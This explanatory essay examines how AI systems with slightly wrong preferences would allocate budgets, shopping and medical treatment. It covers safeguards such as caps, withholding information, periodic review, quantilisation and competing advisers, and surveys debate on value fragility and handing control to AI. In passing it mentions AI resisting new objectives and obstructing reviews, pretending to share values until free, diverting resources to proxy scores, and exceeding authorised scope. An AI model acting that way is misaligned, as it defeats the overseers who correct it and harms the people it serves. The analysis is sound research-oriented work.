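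The perfect results for the loyal assistant also depended on the scores being displayed. In a follow-up, the AI systems chose the best option in all 89 valid answers when they could see the scores, but in only 26 of 90 when they had to calculate them from a formula. Claude was right in all 18 of its answers, and the other four systems were right in only 8 of 72. This test did not use the latest reasoning models to their full extent, and a calculator would solve the problem. But it shows that including a correct welfare function in the instructions is not enough if the system miscalculates it.

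### Shopping for a customer

Shopping agents make smaller allocation decisions by dividing a customer's money among sellers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where customers' AI agents dealt with the AI agents of restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might ask for a particular dish at a restaurant with live music and outdoor seating.

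The researchers gave each customer a utility function. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. If the items cost $10 on average, a suitable order at $9 leaves the customer $11 better off. The same order from a restaurant without the outdoor seating she required leaves her $9 worse off. The researchers could therefore compare each agent's purchases with the best possible ones.

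When the search tool supplied the three most suitable businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models still did better than a shopper who knew the prices but not the amenities. So the agents helped customers by asking businesses for details that a menu leaves out.

However, when the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Having more options can in principle make up for an error in an agent's preferences, but only if the agent can use the extra options.

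The agents were also too quick to accept the first offer. Bansal and colleagues report that responding fast gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Customers had asked for a low price and the right amenities, not speed. If many shoppers used such agents, restaurants would have reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found similar weaknesses on ordinary shopping pages. The market shares of competing fitness watches and staplers changed depending on which AI model did the shopping. A product's position on the page affected its chances of being chosen, all else equal, and telling the agent to ignore position did not significantly reduce this effect. The effect persisted when the agent received a plain list of data with no images. Sellers could also gain substantial market share by having another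 AI rewrite their product descriptions.

As with the savers who share one AI manager, each customer loses little if her agent picks the first of two similar staplers, but if most agents do the same, the seller of the second might lose most of its sales.

### What people ask an AI to do

People may also behave less honestly when they delegate to a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025). Participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. About 75% were honest when they wrote rules for a machine to report it, and between 12% and 16% were honest when they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit.

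People who give an AI a vague goal can profit from its lie without telling the lie themselves or explicitly asking for it. Language models were also more willing than human agents to follow plainly dishonest instructions. In these cases the AI does what its principal wants, so her regret is low, but the harm falls on someone else. This is a problem for any allocation based on what people report. If AI agents exaggerated applicants' needs, a city would allocate its housing using worse information, however good its own system was.

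### Governments

Governments are starting to give AI systems larger roles. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use agentic AI, which carries out tasks instead of only answering questions, in half of its government services. The plan is too recent to provide evidence of how well such systems allocate resources. The best-documented public failures come from older and much simpler programs.

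Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the program often took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first six months of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The program would calculate her income as A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she was unemployed, and send her a bill that she would have to prove wrong.

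Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia, which approved a settlement in 2021. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused large numbers of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Under its all-or-nothing approach, a parent who lacked proof of payment for a small part of her childcare bill could have to repay the whole allowance. In a December 2020 report, a parliamentary committee called the treatment of these families an unprecedented injustice. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had also used nationality as an indicator in a system that automatically rated applications for risk.

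These older systems applied bad rules and had no preferences. The Australian program had no utility function that could undervalue poor people or be made more humane. Officials and politicians chose the rules and kept them despite complaints. An AI with perfect welfare weights would cause similar harm if the law required it to average incomes or demand full repayment. Automation made the harm worse by applying the same mistake to hundreds of thousands of people.

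In 2026, some leading AI models did not reliably stay within the scope their developers had authorised. This failure is separate from having the wrong weights, since an AI that ranks every budget correctly can still spend money without permission.

### What nobody has measured

No one seems to have published a measurement yet of an AI system's regret against a stated welfare standard in a real allocation. The experiments on working hours and shopping come closest, because they calculate how far each choice falls short of the best one. But the workers and customers are invented, with much simpler utility functions than real people have. Official inquiries cover real people, but they examine whether decisions were lawful and what they cost, not how the outcome compares with the best one the government could have achieved with the same money.

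To measure regret, a city would have to publish its welfare weights before seeing any proposals, and record which options were available. It could then have an AI and its usual officials each decide on similar batches of repair grants, and check a year later what each batch had done for residents. This would measure regret only by the city's own weights, which might leave out people outside the city, such as those in a village downstream.

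## Which limits make delegation safer?

A council that delegates its budget today has to guess the size of the AI's preference error. It can protect itself by limiting what the AI may choose, what the AI knows, how long the AI pursues one objective or how hard it searches. It can also consult several AIs with different preferences. Each of these measures has a downside when the AI is well aligned, and none works against every error.

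### A cap on the clinics' share

Take again the AI that knows the right share for clinics, s, but always wants s + b, while the council knows only that s lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the council lets the AI choose any share up to a cap, c. The AI picks s + b when that is below the cap and picks c otherwise. The average loss is

b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − s)² ds, from s = c − b to s = 1

which comes to

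b²(c − b) + (b³ + (1 − c)³)/3

The first term covers the cases where the AI stays under the cap and overshoots by b as usual. The rest covers the cases where it hits the cap. Raising the cap slightly changes the loss at a rate of b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. That is the best cap, and putting it into the formula gives a loss of

b² − (4/3)b³

With a bias of 0.3, the best cap is 0.7, and the AI reaches it whenever s is above 0.4. If the council knew only that s was between 0.4 and 1, its best guess would be the midpoint, which is also 0.7. So the council is letting the AI decide in mild flu seasons and using its own best guess in bad ones.

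| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss if the AI chooses freely | Loss if the council decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At 0.3, the council shouldn't let the AI choose freely, but with a cap it loses about a third less than it would by deciding alone. A cap can therefore rescue an agent that isn't worth trusting without one. The benefit runs out at 0.5, where the AI hits the cap every time and the council is in effect deciding alone. (If the AI has to stop at a share of 1, the free-choice loss at 0.3 is 0.072, which the cap still beats.)

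The cap doesn't have to be exactly right. A council that thinks the bias is 0.1 when it is really 0.3 will set the cap at 0.9 and lose 0.063, which is still better than deciding alone. The opposite mistake is worse in relative terms. If the bias is really 0.1 and the council caps the share at 0.7, it loses 0.015, compared with 0.010 with no cap. Even an AI with no bias loses 0.009 under that cap, and all of that loss occurs in the worst flu seasons, when clinics need more than 0.7.

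A cap doesn't stop an AI from underfunding clinics, so a council that knows the size of the bias, b, but not its direction can add a floor at b. The floor doesn't affect an AI that overshoots, because it never goes below b, and an AI that undershoots never reaches the cap. The loss is the same b² − (4/3)b³ in either case. But flood defence needs its own minimum if the AI gives it no weight, because an AI limited only by a cap on clinics can send the money to schools.

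### Telling the AI less

An agent can also do less damage if it has less information. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who has to decide which facts about patients to show an AI without knowing whether the AI is helpful or hostile.

Suppose a hospital knows that 30% of its patients need a risky treatment but not which ones. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The hospital gives the AI an extra attribute of the patients, and the AI reports how that attribute relates to need. The hospital treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need treatment. A hostile AI can lie about the relationship, but its report has to agree with the hospital's records, so it must imply that 30% of patients need treatment overall.

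If the attribute picks out 10% of patients, the largest possible gain is 0.10, when all of them need treatment and the AI correctly says so, and the largest possible loss is 0.10, when none of them do and the AI says they do. The AI can't get the other 90% treated, because at least half of them would have to need treatment. That would be 45% of all patients, and the hospital knows that only 30% need it. The drawback is that a helpful AI can identify at most 10 of the 30 patients in every 100 who need treatment.

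In general, an attribute that picks out a share q of patients is worth q at best and −q at worst, for any q up to 0.3. If the chance of a hostile AI is α, and we assume that a hostile AI produces the worst case and any other AI the best, the expected value is q(1 − 2α). The hospital should therefore reveal an attribute that picks out 30% of patients if α is below one half, and reveal nothing if it is above. Revealing an attribute that picks out a smaller share makes sense only if the hospital has a separate limit on the worst case, such as a rule that it may never mistreat more than 10% of patients.

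The choice is less stark when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. If 40% need it, a hostile AI with an attribute that splits patients 40/60 can tell a more damaging lie. It can report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group does, which matches the records because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. If in fact everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does, the hospital treats 60% of its patients, none of whom need it.

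| What the hospital reveals | Value with a helpful AI | Value with a hostile AI | Best choice when the chance of hostility is |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute that splits patients 40/60 | 0.40 | −0.60 | below 1/3 |
| An attribute that picks out just under 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

Fudenberg and Liang call the middle row a "hedge" and show that it exists only for groups where between one-third and two-thirds of patients need treatment. A hospital with several such groups should hedge first in the group with the most uneven split between patients who need treatment and those who don't. In one of their examples, 65% of one group and 52% of another need a cardiac ablation, a treatment for irregular heartbeat. By their formula, the hospital should start hedging in the 65% group once the chance that the AI is hostile passes one in eight, letting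 the AI change the treatment of 30% of the group. In the 52% group, hedging would let the AI change the treatment of only 4% of patients and give up nearly all of its help, so it isn't worth doing until the chance reaches about 48%.

The hospital can do better still if it knows how much an attribute could reveal. The ideal attribute can prove that a patient needs treatment but never that one doesn't. Suppose again that 30% need treatment and there is an even chance that the AI is hostile, so nothing in the basic version has a positive expected value. If the hospital is sure that at least one patient in six needs treatment in every group the attribute creates, even a hostile AI can't direct the treatment only to people who don't need it. The best such attribute leads the hospital to treat 16% of patients, which is worth 0.16 with a helpful AI and −0.11 with a hostile one. Some disclosure remains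 worthwhile until the chance of hostility passes 71%. But few hospitals will know such a bound for an attribute they have never studied.

Fudenberg and Liang model the AI as either perfectly aligned or set on doing harm, and leave partial alignment to future work. A hospital that used their rule on a mildly biased system would withhold far too much information, because it would be guarding against lies that such a system has no reason to tell. The method is suited to systems that might be deceptive. It also depends on the AI not working out what the hospital has withheld. For example, the AI could infer something about a patient's age from whether they have a TikTok account, which is one of the attributes Fudenberg and Liang mention.

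### Holding things fixed and changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that fully optimizing an incomplete objective can do arbitrarily large harm. They also propose remedies, the simplest of which is to stop the AI from changing anything its objective leaves out.

Suppose the city splits its 100 units evenly among clinics, schools and flood defence, and the AI's objective covers only clinics and schools. If flood defence stays at 33.3, the AI divides the other 66.7 into 41.7 for clinics and 25 for schools. The city's loss falls from 6.7% of its budget to 4.3%. Any gain by the AI's measure is also a gain for the residents, because nothing else they value has changed.

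But freezing a budget line also preserves old mistakes. If the city had been spending only 5 units on flood defence, it would go on doing so and lose 13%, however well the AI divided the rest. Budget lines are unusually easy to freeze, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it is hard to stop an AI from affecting a large and partly unknown set of things. Some researchers instead penalise any large change to the world, but that also limits how much good the AI can do.

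Their other remedy is for the human to review the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the AI a new objective or switch it off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because an AI might wreck flood defence for a tiny gain at the clinics before the next review. If the council can't rule that out, its safest choice is to switch the AI off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI is *efficient*, meaning that it takes resources from an omitted use only to put them into the uses it values.

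If the AI is efficient, the council should choose an objective that includes the uses where an extra unit currently does the most good. Any efficient improvement in this objective also improves true welfare, as long as the world stays close enough to where it started (Theorem 3).

In the evenly split city, an extra unit does the least good at flood defence, so an AI that can handle two uses should get clinics and schools. Suppose it moves one unit a month out of flood defence, mostly to clinics, directly toward the split that is best by its own objective.

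| Months | Left for flood defence | City's loss, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 6.7% |
| 12 | 21.3 | 0.8% |
| 14 | 19.3 | 0.6% |
| 24 | 9.3 | 5.2% |
| 30 | 3.3 | 19% |

A council that reviews the objective every year will stop the AI near the best point, but if it waits 30 months, it will find the city much worse off than at the start. In the theory, the AI's top speed multiplied by the time between reviews must be less than the distance over which its changes are sure to help. That distance is about 25 units on the route in the table, but it would be about 13 if the AI sent everything to the schools first. A council that can't predict the route should plan for 13 units, which means a review at least once a year for this AI and about every five weeks for one that moves ten units a month. An AI that redoes the budget in a second needs a speed limit, because no committee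 can keep up with it.

Combining both remedies works better than using either alone. At each review, the council lets the AI reallocate only between the most and the least pressing use and freezes the others. Starting from the even split, clinics are the most pressing use and flood defence the least. The AI divides their 66.7 units into 47.6 for clinics and 19.0 for flood defence, and the loss falls to 0.25%. Schools are now the least pressing use, so the council pairs them with clinics at the next review, and the loss falls to 0.03%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible allocation, which neither remedy guarantees alone.

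For these reviews, the council only has to say which needs are most and least pressing at the moment, not write down its whole welfare function. But it has to consider every need. If nobody on the council thinks of floods, no review will ever put flood defence on the AI's list or protect it from the AI's changes. The reviews also fail if the AI can obstruct them, for example by resisting a new objective.

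### Searching less hard

*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop, uses chance to make an AI less likely to choose an option that its objective badly overrates. The AI starts from a pool of ordinary options, such as the projects a city's officials might normally fund, ranks them by its objective and picks at random from the top few per cent. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market, with an objective that ignores whether it causes a crash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, where the pick is probably fine even if you can't vouch for any particular apple.

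Picking at random from its top ten proposals would help the AI that scored 1,000 proposals almost perfectly but badly overrated about one in a thousand. Its top choice was worth 1.4 on average, but a random pick from its top ten would average about 2.4, because on average only one of the ten is a mistake. The same limit would make a reliable AI do worse. An AI that scored every proposal correctly would average 2.6 with a random pick from its top ten, instead of 3.2 with its top choice.

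Picking at random from the top 1% makes any option at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw from the whole pool, so the expected harm is also at most 100 times as large. That may still be too much. Suppose an overrated proposal does 100 points of harm instead of being merely worthless. The average harm is then 0.1 points for a random draw, 63 for the AI's top choice, and 10 for a random pick from its top ten, which far outweighs that pick's 2.4 points of benefit. If the AI picks from its top 100 instead, the harm falls to 1 point and the benefit to about 1.7, so the city comes out ahead.

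The right cut-off therefore depends on how much harm the mistakes do, which the city won't know in advance. *Embedded Agency* raises the open problem of how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. The method also relies on the ordinary options being mostly harmless. If every past budget neglected flood defence, a quantilising AI will neglect it too. The protection also weakens for plans with several steps. If an AI makes three linked choices, each from its top 1%, a particular harmful combination can become a million times more likely than in a random draw.

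### Competing advisers

A council might also consult several AIs whose biases differ. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines when someone can do as well with several misaligned AIs as with a single perfectly aligned AI.

In one example, a doctor consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's utility function rewards good treatment but also rewards prescribing its sponsor's drugs. Every drug has a single manufacturer, so one sponsor's gain comes at the others' expense. If all the companies take part, averaging the models' utility functions cancels these biases and leaves the doctor's own utility plus a constant.

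The general condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' utility functions, plus a constant, differs from the user's by at most ε on every action in every state of the world. In the city, an AI with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and another with 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would meet this exactly, because their weights average to the residents' 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Neither AI needs to be close to the residents' preferences, and the council doesn't need to know which average works.

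Collina and colleagues model the AIs as committing to a way of answering questions. The user knows how each one answers, talks to all of them and then chooses what to do. Their Theorem 1 states that in any equilibrium she gets at least what a perfectly aligned AI would have given her, minus 2ε. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose one of the AIs switched to answering as a perfectly aligned AI would. The user would learn her best action and take it, whichever AI had switched.
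2. In equilibrium no AI gains by switching, so this outcome is no better for any of them than the present one.
3. It is therefore no better by any weighted average of their utilities.
4. One such average is within ε of the user's own utility (apart from the constant), so the outcome can be better for her by at most 2ε. She is already that close to the best she could get.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. A perfectly aligned AI must be able to lead the user to her best action, which may be difficult if she has little time to talk. The AIs must all have the same information, so that none can profit from a secret, and they must not collude. Most importantly, the user keeps the final decision, so this is a safer way of taking advice from AI systems and not yet a way of handing decisions over. In a version closer to delegation, the user tries out each AI, then relies only on the one that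 serves her best. Collina and colleagues find that competition to be chosen also protects her in equilibrium, with fewer assumptions about what everybody knows.

Their experiments test whether such averages exist. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using a hand-written prompt, which stood in for a person's values, and then using up to 100 rewordings of that prompt, which stood in for imperfect AIs. The best weighted average of the imperfect AIs matched the original much better than any single one. They found the same with film ratings and with people's answers to opinion surveys. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the best average can always put all its weight on the best single AI. The rewordings were also attempts to express the same thing, so their errors had a good chance of cancelling. The survey result is better evidence because it compares real people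 with existing models.

Averaging the preferences of several AIs cannot supply something that they all lack. If all of the city's advisers give flood defence a weight of 0.05, every average of their preferences does too. Consulting more copies of one model doesn't widen the range of preferences, because the copies share its errors.

In Pinter's model of the economy, competition can fail because every firm's AI agent diverts computing power to the same kind of proxy score, so no mixture of the agents' goals eliminates the diversion. A risk shared by all firms can increase it. Suppose a unit of useful work earns 0.1 and another unit of diversion is worth 1/(1 + b), where b is the amount already diverted. The agent then diverts 9 units. If the risk of a disaster that hits every firm lowers expected profits by 20%, useful work is worth only 0.08 to the agent, and diversion rises to 11.5 units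 before wages adjust.

No single firm has a reason to stop this. An investor in AI capacity treats the chance of a disaster as fixed, because one firm hardly changes it, so the market may build more capacity than is good for people. Rising wages partly offset the benefit of checking the agents more closely. If all firms pay for more checks, useful AI work increases and firms want more workers, which raises wages and makes useful work less profitable. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from new capacity to checks can help, whereas spending more on checks alone may not. Putting many firms' agents under one controller could reduce diversion, because the controller would take the common risk into account, or increase it, because diversion keeps down the wages its firms pay.

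The two models are compatible because they assume different kinds of bias. In the doctors' market, each AI's bias hurts a rival, so rivals have a reason to tell the doctor what one of them leaves out. In Pinter's economy, all of the agents want the same thing, which people don't want. A council should find out whether its advisers err in different directions before it relies on competition between them. It can partly test this by giving them the same budgets and comparing their choices.

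### Which limit for which error?

| Preference error | Limit most likely to help | What the council has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A steady bias on one budget line | A cap, a floor or both | The rough size of the bias |
| Possible hostility | Revealing less | Reliable figures on overall need |
| An omitted good that the council knows about | A minimum, a freeze or regular changes of objective | Which needs are most and least pressing now |
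| Rare but large overrating | Choosing at random among the best ordinary options | How harmful ordinary options can be |
| Biases that differ between AIs | Competing advisers | That the biases roughly cancel |
| A bias that all available AIs share | A cap, a floor or regular changes of objective, but not competition | That the bias exists |

The table omits slightly wrong weights because they often need no limit. When returns fall as spending grows, the loss from these errors is so small that a badly chosen cap could easily waste more.

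The hardest case is a need that nobody has thought of. The council can't set a minimum for it or add it to the objective, and competing AIs trained on the same human writing may overlook it too. Choosing among ordinary options gives some protection, because past budgets may have met the need without anyone noticing. For example, a city might always have kept a meadow by the river for grazing without realising that the meadow also held back floods. A broad freeze or a limit on how much the AI may change in a year would also keep the meadow. But these protections depend on the future resembling the past, and are weakest when an AI faces a decision that no city has made before.

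## Would a nearly aligned AI in charge of everything leave a good future?

A council that dislikes its AI's budget can revise it the next year, but people may get only one chance to make the largest allocation decision, which is who will control most of the world's resources, and perhaps those of other star systems, in the long run. If an AI with slightly wrong preferences made that decision, the future might be slightly worse than it could have been, or it might be worthless. Writers on AI risk disagree about which is more likely, and some argue that people should eventually deliberately hand such decisions to AI systems.

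### One missing value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, gave the pessimistic answer in 2009. His essay *Value is Fragile* claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system that reliably inherits human morals shapes it. He asks the reader to imagine minds with nearly all human values:

- One lacks only boredom. It finds the best possible experience and repeats it until the end of time.
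- Another wants the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether they match anything real. It feels that it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody.
- A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so there may be nobody to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.)

Yudkowsky thinks that some values could be missing without ruining the future, but that several could not. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three whose loss would do the most damage. He adds that people might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these three qualities, which suggests that much of human nature could be missing without a disaster.

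All three minds have omission errors, like the AI that gave flood defence no weight.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the example in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that an AI lacking only a taste for novelty is implausible. Engineers skilled enough to give an AI every other human value could almost surely stop it before it acted on the incomplete set. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with values much further from human ones, such as one drive a bit like curiosity and another a bit like conservation. It might keep humanity alive but change people to suit its tastes, just as many people who love nature would gladly remove parasites from it.

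### Errors of omission and errors of degree

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that training would remove a value entirely, though she doesn't dispute that this could be disastrous. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Grace (2022) points out that a drawing without a nose hardly looks like a face, but image generators almost never forget the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learns from a huge number of examples makes smaller mistakes.

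Grace also argues that an exact match is unnecessary. People have somewhat different values from one another, and probably still would after a lot of reflection, so human values span a range. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how her reflection went. A future controlled by an AI with values in this range would be no worse for any given person, on average, than one controlled by other people.

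The question is then how far an AI's values will be from the ones its developers intended, a distance Grace calls *d*. Limited training data increases *d*. Training might also produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to share its developers' values until it is free to pursue its own, in which case *d* could be enormous. If developers can avoid this, Grace finds it plausible that *d* would be very small. She can't think of a slight difference that would be catastrophic, though she mentions one candidate: an AI that takes people's inaction as a wish to keep everything as it is, and so crushes any effort to improve things.

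In the city's budget, slightly wrong weights wasted almost nothing, but nearly ignoring flood defence wasted more than half. So Yudkowsky seems right about omissions, and Grace seems right about small errors in the weights. They disagree mainly about which kind of error training will produce.

But the comparison with faces is imperfect, because an image generator draws typical faces, whereas an optimiser looks for the option with the highest score. A model that draws faces well might still give its highest score, out of all possible images, to one that isn't a face. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) applies Goodhart's law to the whole future. If the AI's utility function is no longer correlated with the true one across the vast range of options that a powerful AI can search, its favourite option is no better for people than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith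 doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it needs an account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

Grace doubts that future systems will optimise this hard. No physical system can fully maximise a utility function, because the calculations are too large. Many useful systems might just make a goal more likely without searching for every new way to achieve it. For example, software that makes plans for a supermarket chain might never consider manipulating everyone's brains to raise the chain's profits. AI systems' goals might also be short-term. A chess player who mainly wants to win her current timed game doesn't use that time to gather resources to invest in playing better chess.

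*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a forum post, traces much of this dispute to how developers will reach very capable AI. A system that repeatedly rewrites itself would probably become a strict maximiser. If a large economy of AI systems builds the next generation instead, customers' demand for trustworthy products may favour systems that pursue goals less single-mindedly. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) contend that existing work answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk avoids them, and that current alignment techniques are probably insufficient.

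### Would other people do any better?

If a slight difference in values between an AI and humans would ruin the future, a slight difference between people should too. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with wonderful experiences inside a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends would destroy everything of value if they controlled the future. Two utilitarians with slightly different theories of the best pleasure might each find the other's ideal universe nearly worthless. The argument would even imply that a woman should not trust her future self, since a book or a love affair might change her values a little.

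Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would produce a future far better than one full of paperclips, the standard example of what a misaligned AI might make. He takes the regress as a reason to question the premises, especially the claims that small differences are disastrous and that somebody will optimise the universe to the limit.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* treats disagreement among people as a danger in its own right. A utilitarian and a Christian may both work to reduce poverty today. With vastly more power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient producers of pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God, and each would consider the other's future a terrible loss.

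People who believe that value is fragile have several answers. One is that arguing over whose values should win is pointless while an AI is about to kill everyone. That may be a good reason to work together, but it doesn't show that human values are close enough to each other.

A better answer is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, because they have similar bodies, genes and ways of growing up, which no AI shares. AI Impacts also lists such agreement as the main counterargument. Carlsmith calls it a strong and convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended. Anyone who makes it also has to explain why an AI that learned from human writing wouldn't come to agree with people too. Yudkowsky's explanation, which Carlsmith quotes, is that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its values, so reflection can lead to many different, equally consistent sets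 of values. Carlsmith points out that this explanation applies to people as well.

Yudkowsky could also reply that he never asked for a future that copies present human values. *Value is Fragile* allows for a good future full of strange beings whose pursuits nobody alive today could understand, as long as their values descend from human ones. This makes the range of good futures much wider, and the argument proves less about friends who like simulations. But it also makes a good future easier for a nearly aligned AI to achieve.

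Carlsmith emphasizes power more. People have never shared a utility function, and they live together partly because nobody can impose their own on everyone else. On this view, it is frightening for *any* agent, human or AI, to become dictator of the universe. But having many powerful AI systems isn't enough. If one system's goal is to make staples and another's is to make drawing pins, a balance of power between them doesn't benefit people, so those who care about people need some power of their own.

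A reader's comment under the essay goes further and argues that population growth also fills the world with people whose values differ from one's own, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes them worse off. The commenter admits that the comparison fails if AI systems are warlike or band together against humans.

### An AI with several goals

An AI might value human welfare as one goal among several. If it puts a tenth of its weight on human welfare, people may or may not get a future a tenth as good as the best possible one, depending on how the AI combines its goals.

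Let x be the share of all resources that the AI spends on human welfare and w the weight it gives to that goal. The rest goes to its other goal, say making paperclips. If the value of each goal is proportional to the resources spent on it, and the AI adds them up, it maximises

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x)

It then spends everything on the goal with the larger weight, as the city's AI did when returns were constant, so human welfare gets nothing even if its weight is 49%.

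An AI that instead maximises w ln(x) + (1 − w) ln(1 − x) would choose x = w, like the AI that divided the budget in proportion to its weights. Because human welfare is proportional to resources in this example, a weight of 10% secures 10% of the best possible future. Developers could get the same result by giving each goal a fixed share of the resources.

People can do much better if they need relatively little. Suppose human welfare, as a share of its maximum, is 1 − e^(−x/k). A share k of all resources then secures 63% of the maximum, 2k secures 86% and 3k secures 95%. Paperclips are still proportional to resources, and the AI again adds up its two goals. It gives resources to people until a little more would do as much for its paperclips, which happens when

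(w/k) e^(−x/k) = 1 − w

People end up with 1 − k(1 − w)/w of their maximum welfare, or nothing if this number is negative. The table shows how much they get when the weight is 1%.

| k, as a share of all resources | Resources spent on people | Human welfare, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 0.0009% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.23% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 0.35% | 51% |
| Above 1% | 0 | 0 |

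An AI whose objective is mostly to make paperclips might still leave people with almost everything they want, if their wants are modest on the scale of the universe. But the weight its objective gives to those wants has to be much larger than k. If both are one millionth, people get practically nothing.

This hopeful result assumes that one of the AI's goals is human welfare, correctly and completely specified. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a partly humanlike AI would have such a goal. An AI that wants "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might also hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. They present these as illustrations, not predictions. They also expect an AI's other preferences to distort any small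 preference it has for people.

The result also fails when one goal harms another. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, mentions two rival views about how many people there should be. *Totalism* adds up everyone's welfare. *Critical-level* views count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above some level. Suppose this level is 2 and one unit of resources can support either of the following:

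| Use of one unit | Value under totalism | Value under the critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives with a welfare of 1 each | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| One life with a welfare of 10 | 10 | 8 |

If an AI divides resources equally between the two uses, the outcome averages 505 per unit under totalism, about half the maximum. Under the critical-level view, it averages −496, far worse than an empty universe. For the outcome to be no worse than an empty universe on that view, the larger population could get only about 0.8% of the resources, and the outcome would then have less than 2% of its maximum value under totalism. Real values may conflict less than this, but giving every goal a share of the resources is a good compromise only if each side can at least tolerate what the others do with theirs.

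### The case for handing over

So far a nearly aligned AI has been something that might happen to people. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they should aim for it, and eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. Forethought, a research organisation, published the essay as a guest post, and the views are the blogger's own. The argument is that AI systems could be more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. The essay sets six conditions for handing over:

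- There is strong evidence that the AI isn't hiding its real aims, either because it behaves well when it could get away with misbehaving or because researchers can inspect its motives directly.
- It is better at philosophy than the best humans, and really wants to find out what is right.
- It keeps revising its values and doesn't lock in its present ones.
- Its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
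- It is intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and immensely superior to people before it makes most of them.
- It has done well at lower stakes, such as running a company, and has then advised people on large decisions for some time.

Present systems don't meet all of these conditions, as Bentham's Bulldog accepts. For example, Ajayi and colleagues found that these systems' preferences aren't yet consistent. The last condition is also weaker than it looks, because an AI that runs a company well has only shown what it does with a company's options. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that good behaviour in familiar settings is little evidence of what an AI would do with vastly more options.

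But the AI doesn't have to be perfect, because the alternative is to leave these decisions to people. Nearly every past society accepted things that most people now find appalling, such as slavery and torture, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to make no such mistake. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that neglecting the suffering of wild animals may be one of ours. The largest future mistake might concern digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers and could greatly outnumber humans. If they can suffer and people ignore it, the harm could be enormous.

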